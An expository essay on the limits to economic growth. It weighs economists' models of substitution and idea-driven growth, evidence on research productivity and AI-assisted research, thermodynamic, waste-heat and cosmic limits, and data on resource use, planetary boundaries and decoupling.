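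Nobody can bake a thousand cakes from the flour for one, but people might value one superb cake more than several bad ones. That does not show that the value people get from a kilogram of flour can rise without limit. A drinks can, for example, can be made lighter, but it still needs enough material to hold a drink. The engineer Robert Ayres, whose views Couix reports, sided partly with Stiglitz. He accepted that all services have a material base, but he thought there was no finite limit to the service a given material can provide, since people can reuse, repair and recycle it. Daly thought that even a service uses something or somebody for some period of time.

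Stiglitz also said that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years. He explained that economists write the equations as if they ran to infinity, but "no one takes these limits seriously". He thereby gave up the finite-stock claim as a conclusion and kept something closer to the near-term claim. He had already set aside the very long run in his 1979 chapter, noting that endless population growth would eventually make people outweigh the Earth.

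Georgescu-Roegen's comments on that chapter anticipated this defence. He wrote that if economists are speaking only about the next few decades, they cannot also say that markets will protect all later generations, and that if they mean growth can continue in every "immediate future" to come, they must defend a claim about all time. Couix notes that several economists in the 1997 exchange suspected Stiglitz of inventing the short horizon to escape criticism. That is unfair to Stiglitz, who had stated this horizon in 1979, but Solow's 1974 article had used a time scale suited to finite resources.

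Solow replied that the "essence of the matter" lies in replacing nonrenewable resources with renewable ones, but his 1974 model has no renewable resource. Couix finds that economists also used "substitution" loosely throughout the dispute. They used it to mean changing from oil to coal, buying goods that need fewer materials, or building machines that save fuel, and a formula with one kind of capital and one resource represents none of these separately. He concludes that neither side proved its case.

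Solow later changed his emphasis, writing in 2009 that it was more sensible to think of the very long run in terms of a "backstop" technology that could take over permanently, such as solar or wind power, than in terms of spreading a fixed stock over endless time. For energy, this removes the need to get ever more service from each tonne, because sunlight keeps arriving. But this claim differs from the finite-stock claim, and anyone who defends it still has to explain where the copper and steel for the solar panels and turbines will come from.

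### Ideas as the source of growth

In Stiglitz's model, technology improves at a rate *g* that the model does not explain. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1989) attributes growth to deliberate research by firms seeking profit.

Romer started from the premise that ideas are non-rival, so every cable factory can use the formula for a better alloy at once. His other examples are chemical processes, chip designs and mechanical drawings. The first copy of each is expensive, but later copies cost almost nothing. A country that doubles its factories, workers and materials can therefore double its output without paying to develop the alloy again. If it also improves the alloy, output more than doubles.

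The low cost of copying makes research hard to pay for. If any firm could copy the alloy for free, competition would drive the price of cable down to the cost of making it, and the inventor would never recover the cost of the research. Romer therefore assumed that inventors can partly exclude others, for example with patents, and earn a monopoly profit. He concluded that markets devote too little effort to research, because inventors don't collect all the benefits of their ideas. He also found that a large population is not enough for growth. The number of skilled people matters, and so does how many of them do research. Romer's result implies that somebody must have a reason to make a thing before many people can share it, as they do Simon's genie in the jug.

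Romer also assumed that researchers build on everything already known. In a simplified version of his model, if a thousand researchers raise knowledge by 2 percent this year, the same number will raise it by 2 percent every year, however much people know by then. Constant research effort therefore produces exponential growth forever, which would supply the 3 percent a year needed in the 100-tonne example.

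Groth and Schou (2002) call such models "knife-edge" because they depend on one quantity having exactly the right value. Suppose the number of new ideas a year is proportional to existing knowledge raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, which nobody has a good reason to expect, knowledge grows at a steady rate. At 0.9, the growth rate has halved by the time knowledge is a thousand times greater. At 1.1, it has doubled by that point, and it keeps rising until knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date.

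In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ideas should be plentiful because researchers can combine existing ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. The number of combinations soon exceeds anyone's ability to try them, so Weitzman concluded that growth is limited by the work of turning promising combinations into something usable. For example, if researchers can test a thousand pairs a year and one in a hundred works, they add ten ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested.

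Weitzman's argument is better than simply pointing to infinite combinations, because it separates the number of possible ideas from the speed at which people can find the good ones. But it doesn't establish how many are good, the question Percival's imagined sceptic raised with his comparison to melodies. Combinations that are useful overall may also do nothing to reduce the amount of copper in a cable.

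### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the best-known test of Romer's assumption of steady returns. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If Romer's assumption holds, research productivity should stay constant.

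"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity, the growth produced per unit of research effort, has fallen steeply. For decades, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Since growth is the product of the two, it has slowed to a little over half its earlier rate. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so a country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

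One objection is that researchers may now be spread over more products. If the number of products doubles, it can take twice as many researchers to improve them all at the old rate, even if each is as productive as before. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this and looked within single lines of research, including computer chips and crop yields, where they also found that research productivity had declined.

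The economist Thomas Philippon raised another objection in *Additive Growth* (2022), arguing that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. Adding 1 to 100 is 1 percent growth, while adding 1 to 200 is half a percent, so percentage growth falls even if researchers achieve just as much. This explains part of the decline but not all of it, since adding the same amount took many more researchers over time.

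A finite stock also could not provide steady service forever if the service from each tonne rose by equal yearly amounts. If a tonne of copper provides 1 unit of service in the first year, then 2, 3, 4 and so on, a country that wants 1 unit every year needs 1 tonne, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and these amounts eventually add up to more than any stock. The country could still get unlimited total service by letting the yearly amount decline slowly. If the service per tonne rose as the squares, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, total use would stay below 1.65 tonnes, so a finite stock could last.

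The most direct challenge came in 2025, when Teresa Fort and four colleagues published *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, and that the connection between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting had declined. If they are right, inventors are doing as well as ever and something else, such as weaker competition or slower adoption, is holding output back. A patent is a poor measure of an idea's importance, and firms may patent more for legal reasons, but Fort and her colleagues also looked separately at high-quality patents and found little sign of a general decline.

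Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, suggests that research might become less productive as the knowledge it requires grows. Inventing the stirrup took an understanding of horses, leather and ironwork, while the Covid-19 vaccines took doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. Researchers now study for longer before they can contribute, and they must work in larger teams because no one person can learn everything required. Kenny admits that his evidence often relies on patent counts and on productivity figures that miss many of the ways technology improves people's lives.

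All these studies measure output per worker, patents or progress in particular industries, not service per tonne of copper. A slowdown in general productivity makes continued 3 percent gains in that service less likely, but high copper prices might still draw enough researchers to the problem to sustain them.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

If each researcher produces less growth, the number of researchers has to keep rising to maintain the growth rate. That is possible while populations grow and more people go to university, but women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average. Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) examines what happens in models like Romer's if the world's population shrinks for ever.

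If the population keeps shrinking, knowledge stops growing at some finite level. Suppose knowledge is growing by 2 percent a year when the population and the number of researchers both begin to shrink by 1 percent a year. Even on Romer's generous assumption, the growth rate of knowledge then also falls by 1 percent a year, and knowledge never exceeds about 7.4 times its starting level. If ideas also become harder to find at roughly the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, knowledge doesn't quite double. Living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero, an outcome Jones called an "empty planet".

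Once knowledge has a ceiling, so does the service that a fixed stock of copper can give. Jones's mathematics therefore supports Simon's view of population growth. But a shrinking population also needs less copper. If it falls by 1 percent a year forever, all future years of life add up to 100 for each person alive today. A country could divide its copper equally among those years, giving everyone the same amount each year without any new inventions. Nobody would run short, even though the finite-stock claim would be false.

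Jones's result depends on the population shrinking indefinitely, but birth rates could recover. More of the existing population could also do research. Kenny argues for reducing discrimination in who gets the chance to innovate, and cites a World Bank estimate that human skills made up 64 percent of the world's wealth in 2018, compared with 6 percent for natural resources such as farmland and minerals. If many capable people never get the chance to invent, giving them that chance could keep the supply of ideas growing for some time after the population peaks.

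### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

AI could change these results more than a recovery in births would. In Jones's model, the supply of researchers shrinks with the population because people do the research. If AI systems can do it, the supply depends on how many computers people build, which can grow while the population falls.

How much this helps again depends on substitutability, this time between steps in research and production. Suppose developing a new cable takes nine months of design followed by a three-month durability test. If AI did the design instantly, the project would finish four times as fast, but it could go no faster until someone found a way to shorten the test. When every step is necessary, the one that improves most slowly limits overall progress. Economists call such steps weak links or bottlenecks.

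Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, published in early 2026. They use American data to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth, then build a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates slowly in the model, mainly because people still do some necessary tasks and improve at them slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. The estimate relies on the pace of earlier automation, so it would be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

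Pascual Restrepo reached a different conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) by assuming that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work. Under that assumption, people automate every bottleneck as computing power expands, growth doesn't depend on any work left to humans, and output grows in line with computing power. Restrepo and Jones therefore disagree less about economics than about whether some necessary task will resist automation, and for how long.

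If Restrepo is right, a shortage of researchers would no longer limit knowledge, but the supply of chips and electricity for computers would. Making these takes matter and energy. AI could find a better alloy sooner than human engineers would, but if the laws of nature set a minimum amount of copper for a given current, neither could get below it.

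## What physics allows

Growth economists had to assume either that there is a limit to the service a tonne of copper can provide or that there isn't. Physicists can calculate some limits, usually starting from the second law of thermodynamics, also called the entropy law.

### The entropy law and recycling

Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how evenly energy or matter has spread out. A hot cup of tea in a cold room could drive a tiny engine, because heat flows from the tea to the air. Once the tea has cooled, the room contains just as much energy as before, but that energy can no longer drive the engine. According to the entropy law, the entropy of an isolated system, one that neither energy nor matter can enter or leave, never falls.

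Georgescu-Roegen built an economic theory on this law in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). In his view, an economy takes in concentrated fuels and ores and turns them into waste heat and scattered refuse. He later wrote that every Cadillac uses up low entropy that could have gone into a plough or a spade, and so reduces the number of future human lives. In *Energy and Economic Myths* (1975), he wrote that many people hope human ingenuity will somehow defeat the law because they would rather not rule out the immortality of mankind.

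He also argued that matter, like energy, degrades irreversibly, and proposed this as a fourth law of thermodynamics. Tyres leave rubber along the road and coins lose metal in people's pockets, and nobody can gather all of it up again. Daly similarly wrote in *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, published by CASSE, an organisation that campaigns for a steady-state economy, that people could abolish scarcity if they could use the same matter and energy over and over, but that the second law rules this out.

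Daly is right about energy when he writes, in the review that McDonagh reprints, that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. McDonagh replies that the entropy law requires a closed system, and that the Earth is open because the Sun supplies it with energy every day. Sunlight does remove any near-term threat of running out of useful energy, since the Sun will keep the Earth habitable for about a billion years. But it doesn't restore burned coal. A tree can turn carbon dioxide back into wood, using more solar energy than the wood will release when it burns.

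Sunlight makes a bigger difference for matter. The Earth receives only about a kilogram of meteorites a second, but people with enough energy can concentrate scattered material. *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (Ayres, 1999) shows that the second law of thermodynamics allows total recycling, but only if there is an outside source of useful energy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material.

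Recyclers can go back to dumps for material they missed. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of copper a year and loses 10 to dumps. If it can recover 1 percent of the copper in the dumps each year, the dumps will grow until they hold 1,000 tonnes. From then on, 10 tonnes go in and 10 come out every year, and the country needs no more ore. A 90 percent recovery rate limits a tonne of copper to ten tonnes of total use only if the copper lost to dumps is never recovered.

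Recovering 1 percent a year may be too optimistic. Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2026), in *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints*, accept that recycling is possible in principle but doubt that people can do it fast enough on sunlight. Manufacturers mix pure metals into alloys and tiny components, then ship them worldwide. The more dilute the metal becomes, the more waste a recycler has to collect and process for each kilogram recovered. Sunlight delivers less than 1,000 watts per square metre, so gathering a lot of power takes a lot of land and equipment. If the country could recover only 0.1 percent of the copper in its dumps each year, the dumps would have to hold 10,000 tonnes before recovery matched losses.

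Halloy and colleagues conclude that industry must shrink in absolute terms. They show that the speed of recycling could become a limit, but not that today's industry has passed it. They write that the exact boundaries remain uncertain, and by their figures people use about one ten-thousandth as much power as the Sun delivers to Earth.

Waste also limits the scale of human activity in the model in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), because the planet can absorb only so much of it. Recovering part of the waste raises that limit, just as recycling stretches a supply of metal, but only complete recovery removes it. Running the treatment plants also uses resources, which lowers the scale of activity that the resource supply can support.

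### When ordinary rock becomes ore

Brown, Bonner and Weir (1957), scientists at the California Institute of Technology, noted that the average grade of copper ore had fallen to about 0.8 percent copper, a sixth of what it was in 1900. They saw no fundamental lower limit to the grade miners could use. They thought miners could extract copper even from 0.01 percent ore, with a suitable process and enough energy to run it. They concluded that with adequate energy "almost any material" in the Earth's crust is a potential resource.

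They believed the rock could supply the energy. A tonne of average granite contains about 4 grams of uranium and 12 grams of thorium, which together hold as much energy as about 50 tonnes of coal. Quarrying, crushing and chemically treating the rock would use up part of this energy, but they thought there was enough to power a highly industrialised world for millions of years, given "adequate brainpower".

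A rough calculation for copper supports them. Suppose crushing and grinding a tonne of rock takes 15 kilowatt-hours, a typical figure for copper ore. At a grade of 0.01 percent, miners must process 10,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Producing the 23 million tonnes that mines supplied in 2025 would then take about 3,450 terawatt-hours, or 2 percent of the energy the world uses. But miners would also have to dig up 230 billion tonnes of rock a year. And in ordinary rock, unlike ore, most copper atoms sit inside other minerals rather than in separate grains of copper minerals. Breaking those other minerals down chemically could take ten times as much energy or more.

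So Brown and colleagues largely replaced a limit on copper with a limit on energy. They expected nuclear power to provide about a third of the world's energy by 2000, but it provided less than a tenth.

Goeller and Weinberg developed the idea in "The Age of Substitutability", the article Simon had relied on. As Daly pointed out, it describes a high plateau, not endless growth. According to his summary, each person on that plateau would use 70 percent as much energy as an American did in the 1970s, and Goeller and Weinberg seriously doubted whether societies and their institutions could sustain it.

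### The waste-heat limit

Energy use on Earth could not grow forever, even if energy were free and unlimited. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first lights a room, moves a lorry or runs a computer. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up to radiate more.

The time left depends on how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how fast energy use grows. The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), gives a solar flux of 1,360 watts per square metre, of which the Earth reflects 29.3 percent. The rest, averaged over the Earth's whole surface, is about 240 watts per square metre, or 123,000 terawatts in total. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) puts world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 20.5 terawatts.

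If energy use starts at *E* and grows at a rate *g*, it reaches *E* × *e*ᵍᵗ after *t* years. Setting this equal to the absorbed sunlight, *S*, gives:

*t* = ln(*S*/*E*)/*g*

The Earth absorbs heat from the Sun about 6,000 times as fast as people now release it. If the rate at which people release heat grew by 2 percent a year, which Balbi and Lingam give as the average for the industrial era, the two rates would be equal after about 435 years. This is the natural logarithm of 6,000, about 8.7, divided by 0.02.

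The planet would become dangerous well before then. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds: a rise of about 6°C, which some simulations suggest could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and a rise of about 42°C, at which the Earth could begin losing its water to space. This table applies their temperature formula to the figures above and counts years from 2022.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 6°C of warming | Years to 42°C of warming | Years until waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
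|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 625 | 835 | 870 |
| 2% | 310 | 420 | 435 |
| 3% | 210 | 280 | 290 |

These are years of warming from waste heat alone. Waste heat is a minor problem at present, adding about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have released.

Murphy assumed that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies it by ten each century. He calculated that waste heat would match sunlight in roughly 400 years and that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water soon afterwards. He uses this to show why such growth must stop, not as a forecast. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion, replying to an earlier version of Murphy's argument, accepts that exponential growth in energy use cannot continue.

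Balbi and Lingam's main result is that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by around 1 percent a year. They count from the start of exponential growth, around 1800, not from today. Their temperature formula supports this for the lower of their two thresholds, which the planet would reach after about 970 years, but reaching the higher one would take almost 1,200. They also conclude that such a planet could never use more than about 10¹⁵ watts, which appears to be a mistake in units. Spread over the Earth, that is 2 watts per square metre, which by their formula would warm the planet by only about 0.6°C.

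The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on anything else. If each unit of energy produced a tenth as much waste heat, energy use could keep growing at 2 percent a year for only 115 years longer.

Solar power reduces the warming from energy use a little, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected, and Balbi and Lingam calculate that this heat is at most about 30 percent of the power produced. But the output of solar panels on Earth is also limited. Perfect panels covering the entire planet would collect about 173,000 terawatts and warm it by about 27°C. Energy use growing 2 percent a year would reach that level in about 450 years.

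Tupy and Deutsch accept that waste heat would be the hard part of using abundant energy. People could offset it for a while by shading the Earth, but by the time it equalled the sunlight Earth absorbs today, they would have to block the Sun entirely and grow their crops under lamps. Any further increase in energy use would have to happen away from Earth. Tupy and Deutsch expect people to get atoms and energy from asteroids and other planets long before they exhaust the Earth, so the limit counts against endless growth on this planet but not against the claim that growth could continue beyond it.

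The waste-heat limit applies only to continued growth in energy use. If energy use levelled off at twelve times its mid-1970s rate, the plateau Goeller and Weinberg describe, it would be about 100 terawatts, and the heat would warm the Earth by less than a tenth of a degree.

### Can value outgrow matter and energy?

A common reply is that people want services, not energy, and that the economy could keep growing while energy use stayed level. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) tested this with a model in which a larger population speeds up innovation. Across a plausible range of assumptions, waste heat either never constrained growth or did so within a few hundred years. Slower population growth could postpone the limit, and so could faster population growth, because it brought more innovation.

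The "never" result deserves some caution because the model uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output per unit of energy can rise without limit. Abbot and Malani also used a more flexible formula, and they argue that people can switch away from scarce resources, citing past changes in resource use. That evidence covers the present range of energy use, as Georgescu-Roegen said of similar estimates in the 1970s. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* models the damage from waste heat, and in its model growth continues only if people deal with the heat.

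Physicists can calculate the maximum energy efficiency of some services. According to Murphy, light-emitting diodes are about ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs and are at about a third of the theoretical maximum for white light. If their efficiency improved by 2.3 percent a year, it would reach that maximum in about 48 years. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient. A defender of unlimited services can fairly answer that people want light only in order to see, and that night-vision glasses might let them see with far less energy, but the glasses have a minimum energy use too.

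Murphy also makes an economic argument against endless growth. Suppose that physical goods make up half of the economy when energy and material use stop growing, and that the economy still grows tenfold each century. Physical goods would make up 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, even though people could not live without them or produce more of them. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could afford to buy all the food and then raise the price. He concludes that the price of essentials would stop falling relative to income, which would eventually stop growth in everything else.

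Murphy's conclusion does not follow just because a good is essential and its supply is fixed. Air is essential and its supply is fixed, but it is free because there is more than enough for everyone. Food could become very cheap in the same way if a stable population already had plenty and machines did the farming. His argument is stronger if growth stops because food or energy has run short, since people would then compete for it.

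In his 2021 essay "This Can't Go On", Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the world economy cannot keep growing by 2 percent a year for another 10,000 years. At that rate, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, because it is about 100,000 light years across. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky did not predict when growth at this rate would end, and he thought it might speed up first.

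The reply that value need not scale with matter has some force here. An economy's size measures what people would pay for its goods, and they often pay for an arrangement of atoms, such as a novel or a medicine. Possible arrangements are not scarce, since even a row of 233 coins can land in more than 10⁷⁰ different ways. Growth of 2 percent a year means only that people find each year's goods about 2 percent better than the last year's, and that could happen 8,200 times in a row without contradiction.

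It is still very hard to believe that present growth rates could last for thousands of years. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, so a galaxy made entirely of brains would hold about 10⁴⁴ of them. Each brain would have to enjoy goods worth 3 × 10²⁶ times everything the world now produces in a year. Like the listener in Percival's comparison with melodies, a brain can tell apart only so many experiences, and it would have to keep finding new ones worth vastly more. Karnofsky's argument is not a proof, because nobody has shown that value per atom has a particular ceiling. But anyone who expects such growth has to explain what could be worth that much.

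The argument doesn't rule out slower growth. If the economy grew each year by a fixed amount equal to 2 percent of its present size, it would be only 165 times its present size after 8,200 years. Supporters of endless progress don't have to believe in endless exponential growth, although many forecasts of prosperity assume it.

### How much is within reach

Leaving the Earth postpones the limits on energy for less time than one might expect. By Murphy's figures, energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would reach the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years, and the combined output of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years after that.

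Settlers cannot expand faster than light. If they spread out in all directions at that speed through evenly scattered stars, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time. Their supply of matter can therefore grow by at most 3/*t* a year after *t* years, which is 0.3 percent a year after 1,000 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would eventually outgrow this supply unless it kept getting more use from each atom.

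The total is finite as well, if current cosmology is right. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. Because of this acceleration, a ship leaving today at almost the speed of light could never reach anything more than about 16 or 17 billion light years away. The region within that distance is less than 5 percent of the volume astronomers can observe, and more galaxies move out of reach every year.

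Deutsch's colonists, who live on the thin hydrogen between galaxies, could thus keep moving to new regions for a very long time, but not forever. They would also use up what they had. *Exponentials vs the universe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that negentropy, the capacity of matter and energy to do useful work, is the only truly non-renewable resource. In its far-future scenario, people have dropped most of the matter within reach into a black hole and live on a space station orbiting it.

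If the reachable stock of matter and energy is finite, the cosmic claim becomes the finite-stock claim on a much larger scale. It can be true only if people can get unlimited service from that stock.

### Endless thought on a finite supply

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a finite supply of energy could support an unlimited amount of thinking. His paper, "Time Without End", relies on thinking being able to use less energy at lower temperatures. Each step of a computation that erases information must release a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature. In a universe that keeps expanding and cooling, later thoughts can therefore use less energy than earlier ones.

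The arithmetic is the same as for the copper that never runs out. Suppose the temperature halves in each era and a society uses half as much energy as in the era before. It can have the same number of thoughts in every era, for ever, and its total energy use never exceeds twice what it used in the first era. But Dyson found that very cold beings would lose heat so slowly that they would overheat if they thought all the time, so they would have to hibernate for longer and longer periods to cool down. Even so, he estimated that a society as complex as the present human species could survive for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in a few hours.

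Dyson's scheme requires the temperature to fall without limit. In 2000, after the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman reached the opposite conclusion in "Life, the Universe, and Nothing". If dark energy has constant density, empty space keeps a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and nothing can stay colder than that permanently. One joule would then be enough for at most about 5 × 10⁵² erasures, so a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. A computer that never erased anything could avoid this limit, but with a finite memory it would eventually have to erase something or repeat itself.

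Krauss and Starkman thought that conscious life must end even without acceleration, partly because any alarm clock that wakes the hibernators uses energy. Dyson disagreed, and later suggested that they might be right about life that works digitally, in separate steps, but not about life that works by continuous change. The second kind would still need an ever colder universe, so this answer does not help if the temperature cannot fall below some minimum.

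Deutsch has changed his account of the far future as the evidence has changed. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he drew on the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that the universe would collapse, and that people could use the energy of the collapse to perform infinitely many computations before the end. The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating counted against that theory. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he suggested that people might harness dark energy, depending on what it turns out to be. They would have to collect it over ever greater distances, so their computers would run ever more slowly, but people who were programs running on those computers would not notice the slowdown.

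Getting work out of dark energy seems impossible if its density is the same everywhere and always. Work requires a difference, such as the one between hot tea and cold air, and perfectly uniform energy provides none. The accelerating expansion would also keep distant regions permanently out of reach. But physicists do not know what dark energy is. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy may be weakening over time. If it keeps weakening, the lowest possible temperature could also fall, and Dyson's scheme might work.

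## What records of material use and damage show

Industry already harms the planet, although its waste heat will not be a problem for centuries. In his reply to Tupy and Pooley on Cato Unbound, Kallis doubts that Simon's victory still matters, because "the problem now is not scarcity, but damage". He cites a United Nations panel's finding that resource use causes 80 percent of global biodiversity loss. He also thinks fossil fuels are behind both the low prices and the damage, because they made it cheap to dig up everything else and are changing the climate.

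### Why materials can be cheap while damage grows

Simon's theory relies on high prices to reward inventors, but there is often no such reward for reducing pollution. Suppose a copper mine does $500 of harm to people downstream for each tonne it produces, and a cleaner process would prevent the harm for $200 a tonne. Switching would leave everyone together $300 a tonne better off but the owner $200 a tonne worse off, so the pollution continues unless a law or a lawsuit makes the owner pay. Without one, even an engineer who found a way to prevent the harm for $50 a tonne would have no customers.

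Better technology can lower a resource's price while increasing the damage from extracting it. Suppose the ore in a district falls from 1 percent copper to 0.5 percent, so miners must dig 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal instead of 100. If larger trucks and better explosives cut the cost of handling each tonne of ore by 60 percent, copper becomes 20 percent cheaper, but miners leave behind about twice as much crushed rock for each tonne of copper. The lower price would satisfy the near-term claim even though the district is worse off.

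Nater (2023) replied to Tupy and Deutsch in *Re: We Will Never Run Out of Resources* on behalf of Population Connection, an American group that campaigns to slow population growth. She argued that if more people meant more problem-solving, today's record population would not be facing the worst environmental crises in history. This does not follow, because a larger population could both solve and cause more problems. But the example of the mine suggests that the solutions might not keep up with the new problems, because inventors mostly work on problems that somebody will pay them to solve.

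### How much people extract and reuse

The International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024), published by the UN Environment Programme, gives the standard figures. World material use grew about 2.3 percent a year, from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to about 106 billion in 2024, and the 2024 figure is partly projected from older data. The panel also reports that daily use per person rose from 23 to 39 kilograms, although 106 billion tonnes divided among 8.1 billion people is about 36 kilograms a day. Extracting and processing materials causes more than 60 percent of greenhouse gas emissions.

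The total combines the weight of crops and wood, fossil fuels, metal ores, and minerals such as sand, gravel and clay, which make up nearly half. Few governments count gravel carefully, so statisticians estimate it, for example from a country's cement use. Critics object that weight is a poor measure of harm, since a tonne of gravel under a road counts the same as a tonne of coal, and a few kilograms of mercury in a river hardly count. The total is still a useful rough guide to how much land people dig up and how much energy they use doing it.

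Circle Economy, a Dutch foundation, calculates what share of this material has been used before. Its *Circularity Gap Report 2025* put the share at 6.9 percent, down from 7.2 percent in the 2023 edition. Recycling had increased slightly, but total use had grown faster.

The 6.9 percent figure understates how well recyclers do, because people eat or burn much of the material they use, and much of the rest goes into buildings and roads that will stand for decades. Circle Economy estimates that even if people recycled everything they could, the share would reach only about 25 percent at present levels of consumption. Scrap supplies about a third of the copper people use, according to the International Copper Study Group.

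Even perfect recycling cannot replace mining while demand is growing. Suppose copper products last 30 years and copper use grows by 3 percent a year. The products that wear out this year contain the copper people used 30 years ago, when demand was 41 percent of today's. If recyclers recovered every gram, miners would still have to supply 59 percent of this year's copper.

### The planetary boundaries

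Since 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and many colleagues have tried to measure damage more directly. They identified nine processes that keep conditions on Earth stable. For each process they chose one or two measurable quantities, called control variables, and a boundary beyond which they judge the risk of serious harm to be rising. One control variable for climate change is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which has a boundary of 350 parts per million and is now above 420. The variable for ocean acidification is how easily corals and shellfish can build their skeletons and shells from the mineral aragonite, and its boundary is 80 percent of the pre-industrial level.

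The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025) lists the boundaries that people have crossed: climate change, the living world, the clearing of land, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, synthetic chemicals and other new substances, and ocean acidification, which joined the list that year. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski and Rockström, 2025) reported that pressure was increasing on all seven. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an online companion to the latest assessment, also counts seven, using 14 control variables. The ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air remain within their boundaries.

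Critics mostly dispute where the boundaries lie and whether some exist, rather than the measurements. In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research centre, argued that six of the nine boundaries have no global threshold. Using less water in Canada does nothing for a dry river in India, so a worldwide limit on fresh water may not help anyone decide where to save it. Defenders reply that a boundary marks rising risk rather than a sudden tipping point, and that local changes can add up. For example, clearing enough of the Amazon could reduce rainfall across the continent.

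"Seven of nine" is also a crude score, because it would stay the same whether carbon dioxide rose to 600 parts per million or fell to 360. The boundaries describe the state of the planet, not how well people live, so the count can get worse while most people live longer than their grandparents did. Longer lives don't show that the damage is harmless, because much of the harm from a warmer climate will come later.

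Nater uses a different measure, writing that people consume renewable resources 1.7 times as fast as the planet can regenerate them, "so by definition, we are running out of resources". The ratio comes from the ecological footprint method, which converts what people use into areas of land and sea. In 2013 Blomqvist and five co-authors pointed out that nearly all the excess is carbon dioxide, which the method converts into the area of forest needed to absorb it. The ratio therefore gives little evidence about whether wood or fish are running out. It mostly measures pollution, which fits Kallis's complaint better than Nater's.

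### Growing while using or emitting less

A country decouples its economy from pollution when its output grows faster than its pollution. In relative decoupling, pollution still increases, as when output grows by 3 percent a year and emissions by 1 percent. In absolute decoupling, output grows while pollution falls, but the damage can still grow. For example, the planet keeps warming until carbon dioxide emissions are close to zero, even while those emissions are falling.

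The result also depends on what a country counts. Domestic accounts include what people extract or emit inside its borders, while consumption-based accounts include what people anywhere extract or emit to make the goods its residents buy. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the same steel from China, its domestic emissions fall, but its consumption-based emissions stay about the same, or rise if the Chinese works is dirtier.

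Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, selected 835 papers from 11,609 references. They found that relative decoupling was common for both materials and emissions, but that long-term absolute decoupling was rare. From 1900 to 2005 the world economy grew about 23-fold and material use about eightfold, so each dollar of output took 63 percent less material. After 2000 even relative decoupling largely stopped, as material use grew about as fast as output.

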